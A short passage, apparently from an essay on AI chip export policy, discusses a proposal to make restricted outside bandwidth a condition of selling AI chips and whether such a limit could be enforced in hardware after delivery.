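An export official can't classify an uninstalled chip by boundary bandwidth, but could make a limit on that bandwidth a condition of the sale. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a security certification for exported chips. One of its examples is selling them in fixed sets with restricted outside bandwidth. Officials would use a property of the chip to decide which sales need the condition, and boundary bandwidth to define the condition. If nobody can inspect the site after delivery, the restriction has to be built into the chips or the pod, which Ansari considers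 speculative.
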